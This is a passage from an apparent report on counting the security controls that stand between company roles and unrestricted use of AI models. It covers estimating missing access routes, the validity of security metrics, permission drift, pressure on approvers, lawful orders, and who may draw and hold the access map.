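*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose a security team finds 12 routes, a language model finds 10, and eight are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they have found 14 different routes, so about one is missing.

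The formula assumes that a route on one map is no more likely than any other route to be on the second. In practice, both teams will tend to find the obvious routes and miss the obscure ones, much as the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same programming mistakes. This inflates the overlap, so the formula underestimates the total number of routes. The estimate is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If the two maps barely overlap, the company knows that its map is far from complete.

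Both teams may also leave out the same role, as Anthropic left out its contractor platforms. The analyst can look for missing roles in non-security records, such as the payroll, supplier list and computing invoices. Anyone the company pays, and any system that runs one of its models, should appear on the map or have a written reason for being left out.

### Whether unvalidated numbers are useful

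Almost every method of measuring security has had too little testing. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed work published between 1981 and 2008 and found that the validity of most methods was still "strikingly unclear". Researchers had seldom compared their measures with data from real operations or with other measures. They had also borrowed assumptions from other fields without good evidence that these hold for security. The mean effort to failure has both problems, because it treats an attacker's progress like the random failure of a machine part, and the group at LAAS had too few attacks to check it against.

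Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, replied that the claim Verendel criticized was too broad. In *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* (2010), he compares security to health, which no number can correctly represent, though many aspects of it are worth measuring. A measure can lead to improvements without being correct. He would therefore test narrower claims, such as whether measurement makes breaches of confidentiality less severe. They disagree less than it seems, since Verendel doesn't reject measurement in principle and mainly objects to relying on it before anyone has validated it.

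This suggests falling back on rankings and changes over time, and ignoring the absolute values. That works if the errors affect everything equally. Doubling every difficulty score on a map, for example, doesn't change which route is easiest. But errors may affect some routes much more than others. In the Swedish exercise, even the ranking was wrong, because the machines that MulVAL put in the safer group were compromised more often.

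Changes in a control count can mislead too, because the count on a map is only an upper limit on the true count. Suppose a company raises a researcher's count on the map from two to four, but the map omits a route that has only one control. The true count was one before the changes and is still one, so the researcher can reach the model as easily as before, even though the map shows an improvement.

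Low counts are much more reliable than high ones. Once a tester has confirmed a route with one control, no discovery elsewhere on the map can raise the role's count above one. Herley argues more generally in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. Herley adds that nobody can refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security, so lists of required measures only grow. A map helps somewhat, because the analyst can delete a control from it and see whether any role's count falls. If none does, the control may be unnecessary, though it could still be guarding a route missing from the map.

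*Practicing a Science of Security* (2017) argues that security research need not meet a strict standard of falsification and that good practitioners already work scientifically. Even if that is right, a company should record its predictions and compare them with what happens. If the map shows that a contractor faces three controls, but a tester gets through after defeating one, the company should find out why and look for the same error in other roles.

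Counts from different dates are also comparable only if they use the same map. Adding a forgotten platform to the map may lower a role's count from three to one even though nobody's access changed. The analyst should then recalculate the earlier counts with the platform included, so that the company doesn't mistake better mapping for worse security.

### Permissions that change daily

Even a correct map soon goes out of date. Suppose that each week there is a 2% chance that some new permission opens a shorter route. The chance that this has happened after *n* weeks is

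1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 23% after 13 weeks and 65% after a year. An annual count would probably be wrong for part of the year.

Comparing the map with live permission data catches most of these changes. The comparison should look for permissions missing from the map, which hide routes, and for arrows whose permissions no longer exist, which waste the analyst's time. A nightly comparison can still miss temporary access. If an administrator grants a permission at ten in the morning and withdraws it at four, it never appears in the nightly data, although six hours may be enough to misuse a model.

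A role's count of controls may be unusually high on the day of a report, so companies should tell overseers the lowest count each role has had. An analyst can find it by replaying a record of permission changes that the people who grant permissions can't edit. Software could also calculate the counts before a new permission takes effect and require another approval if any would fall.

### Favours, pressure and lawful orders

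A permission system records that somebody approved a request, but not why. An approval therefore looks the same on a map whether the approver read the request carefully, signed it as a favour to a friend or gave in to a threat.

Favours are the easiest of these to test. With senior authorisation, a company can send approvers harmless requests that they ought to refuse and count how many they approve. Even if 20 randomly chosen approvers all refuse, the share who would have approved could be as high as 14%, because a company with that share would see 20 refusals in a row about 5% of the time. Lowering that upper limit from 14% to 5% takes 59 refusals in a row. Approvers who know about the tests may also be more careful than usual, and a friend's request is harder to refuse than a stranger's. The company can also ask approvers to explain a random sample of their past approvals.

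A company's organisation chart shows which managers could pressure which staff. For each manager, the analyst can repeat the count without any control that the manager's subordinates operate. At the imagined company, a serving engineer acting alone faces three controls by either route (A, B and D, or C, D and E). Suppose one head of engineering manages the project leads, the serving engineers and the operations managers. An engineer with that person's support no longer faces A, C or E. The first route still has B and D, but the second has only D, so the count falls from three to one.

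This is a worst case, since some subordinates would refuse. Influence also doesn't always follow the organization chart. A founder with no formal position may have more of it than a vice-president, and an engineer may depend on a colleague for a visa or a reference. Outside reviewers can ask staff in confidence whose requests they would find hard to refuse. They should also ask former staff, who have less to lose by answering.

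Lawful orders are a harder case, because the recipient may be unable to refuse. A government may have the legal power to demand access to a model, and the order may forbid the recipient to tell anyone. An approver who must obey such an order does not count as a control against the people who can issue it.

The company can decide in advance who may receive an order from outside and require several people to examine it, including a lawyer and a director who don't report to the chief executive. They may still have to comply, but they can confirm that the order is genuine and covers the access requested. The analyst should list the routes that rely on such orders separately and record who would know if someone used them. Having no controls on these routes may be unavoidable, and overseers should know when that is the case.

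### Who draws the map

The people who run a permission system usually know it best, and they also have the shortest routes to unrestricted model use. If the analyst relies on their description, an administrator can hide a route by not mentioning it. More often, somebody will leave out an old account because they have forgotten it or are embarrassed by it.

Outside reviewers can reduce this dependence by extracting the permission data themselves, using read-only access. They should then compare it with records that other people keep. For example, if the company's computing bill covers 10,000 hours of model use and its logs account for 9,600, the other 400 need to be explained. The administrators could still tamper with both records, but they would need to make the changes agree.

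Incentives can distort the map even if no one hides a route. A team whose performance review depends on its control count might split one approval into two forms that the same person signs, which would raise the count from one to two without adding any protection. Reviewers from outside the team should therefore use the labels for shared dependencies to decide which controls are separate. Testers should be free to try any route, including those that might embarrass the people who hired them.

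### Who holds the map

Anyone who reads a finished map learns which routes are shortest and which colleagues they would need. Showing each team only its own part would protect the map better but hide the routes that cross between teams.

The complete map has to stay with a small group, preferably people who can't change permissions or use the protected models. The map should include its readers as a role. Reading it doesn't remove any controls, but it can show an insider the best route to unrestricted model use, so they make fewer failed attempts that someone might notice.

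Outside reviewers can study the full map on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions. The company can also give them a digital fingerprint of each version. After an incident, the reviewers can use the fingerprint to check whether the company is showing them the map it had at the time. This prevents the company from adding a missing route afterwards and claiming to have known the risk.
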